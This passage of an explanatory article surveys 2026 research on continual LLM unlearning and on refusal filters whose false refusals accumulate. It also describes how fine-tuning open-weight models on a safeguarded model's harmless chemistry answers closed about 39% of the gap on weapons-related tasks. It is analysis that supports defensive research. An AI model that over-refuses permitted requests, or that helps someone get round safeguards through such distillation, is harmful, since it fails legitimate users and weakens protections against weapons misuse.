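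The loss can also grow from round to round, which *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls "cascading degradation". Suppose the company makes the model unlearn what it knows about one member of Susan's club, and later another. Both appear in similar texts, so the first round already weakens what the model knows about the second person. Training just as hard in the second round then goes too far and damages other knowledge. The researchers compared successive unlearning with unlearning each set separately. At similar levels of forgetting, the model lost more general ability with successive unlearning, and the difference kept growing.

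*FIT to Forget* (2026) found that a single removal did little harm, while 25 in a row caused a rapid decline. That experiment used gradient ascent, which is prone to collapse, but gentler methods also have trouble. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model received four successive requests to unlearn news articles. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, its score on the knowledge it should have kept fell by 37.1% between the first request and the fourth. Adding a training term that separates the activations on forget texts from the rest reduced that drop to 3.0%.

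The added term made forgetting weaker with each request, and the two methods' overall scores ended up close together (0.489 and 0.460). A weaker setting of the same term matched the stronger one after the first request but collapsed by the third, so a good result after one request is poor evidence of how a method will perform after ten.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 of the TOFU benchmark's questions and answers about invented authors, in five rounds of 80. After each round, the model's answers about the forgotten authors overlapped with the correct ones about as much as those of a model retrained without that data, and it still answered the other questions decently. But invented authors are an easy case, and five rounds would cover only five months of monthly deletions.

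A paper from October 2026, *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), tested two earlier methods designed for repeated unlearning, including the one from the study of cascading degradation. Neither kept both forgetting and general ability as requests accumulated. The paper's remedy starts from the observation that a small update *d* changes an earlier unlearning objective by about

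*g* · *d*

where *g* is the gradient of that objective. If *d* is at right angles to *g*, the product is zero and the earlier result stays roughly as it was. In a toy model with two weights, if *g* is (1, 0) and the new request calls for an update of (3, 4), the method would remove the first part and apply (0, 4). Each earlier request rules out some directions, so the updates have less room as the list grows. The paper reports better results than existing methods on TOFU and on another benchmark, RWKU.

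Ren and colleagues mention that a company could avoid the accumulation by returning to the original model each time and unlearning the whole list at once. But the company would then have to keep the original model and every text that people had asked it to delete, which is awkward if the aim was to honour their right to erasure.

Adding an entry to a filter's list is quick and doesn't change the model's weights, but false refusals add up. If each entry wrongly blocks one request in a million, 10,000 entries block about 1% of all requests, 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's best weapons filter. Pan and Wang's rules held up over 20 rounds, which is encouraging but a much smaller test than 10,000 entries. Developers should therefore test a growing list regularly on harmless requests, and merge or narrow entries that cause too many false refusals.

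### Harmless answers that train another model

Even if a filter works perfectly, the protected model can help someone do harm, because its permitted answers can be used to train a less protected model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic, Scale AI and the research programme MATS, measured this in chemistry in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They fine-tuned open-weight models on a protected model's answers to harmless questions, then tested them on tasks related to chemical weapons.

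They compared three scores. *W* is the open-weight model's score before the extra training, *F* is its score afterwards, and *S* is the score of the stronger model without its safeguards. The share of the gap that the training closed is

(*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

If the scores were 2 for *W*, 3 for *F* and 4.5 for *S*, the share would be 1/2.5, or 40%. The measured share was about 39%, with Meta's Llama 3.3 as the open-weight model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger one. The share rose when the protected model was more capable and when there were more answers to train on. Training directly on harmful answers still worked better, so the safeguards reduced the help an attacker could get but did not eliminate it.

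Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and leading models have become far more capable since. That could make the problem worse, but open-weight models have improved too, and nobody can infer today's share from the old experiment.

The study also casts doubt on how earlier tests counted successful attacks. Anthropic's filter studies graded answers by whether they contained the expected technical details. When Kaunismaa and colleagues put deliberate mistakes into good answers, that method detected only 10.5% of the mistakes, while their own comparison method detected 50.9%. Their method also agreed with human experts in 88% of cases, against 75% for the earlier method. Some of the attacks counted as successes against the filters may therefore have produced instructions that would fail. The comparison method still missed about half of the mistakes, so the 39% figure is also uncertain.

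Neither filters nor unlearning closes this gap. A filter would have to refuse ordinary chemistry, because each answer is harmless. Removing weapons knowledge from the protected model would probably not help much either, because the answers contained none. They passed on skill in chemistry, which the developer wants the model to keep.

Limiting how much one model can learn from another may help. According to Axios, Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model, including some aimed at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The weaker model's outputs should transfer less ability, but this only helps with requests that the service recognises, and a question about harmless chemistry looks the same whether a student or a future weapons maker sends it.

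The open-weight model is the other place to intervene. Gradient sealing, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, is meant to make a model resist learning a forbidden subject after release. They tested it against training on forbidden material, which is a different problem from training on harmless answers. Even if it worked against both, every publisher of a capable open-weight model would have to apply it before release, and an attacker could still use a model that is already public.
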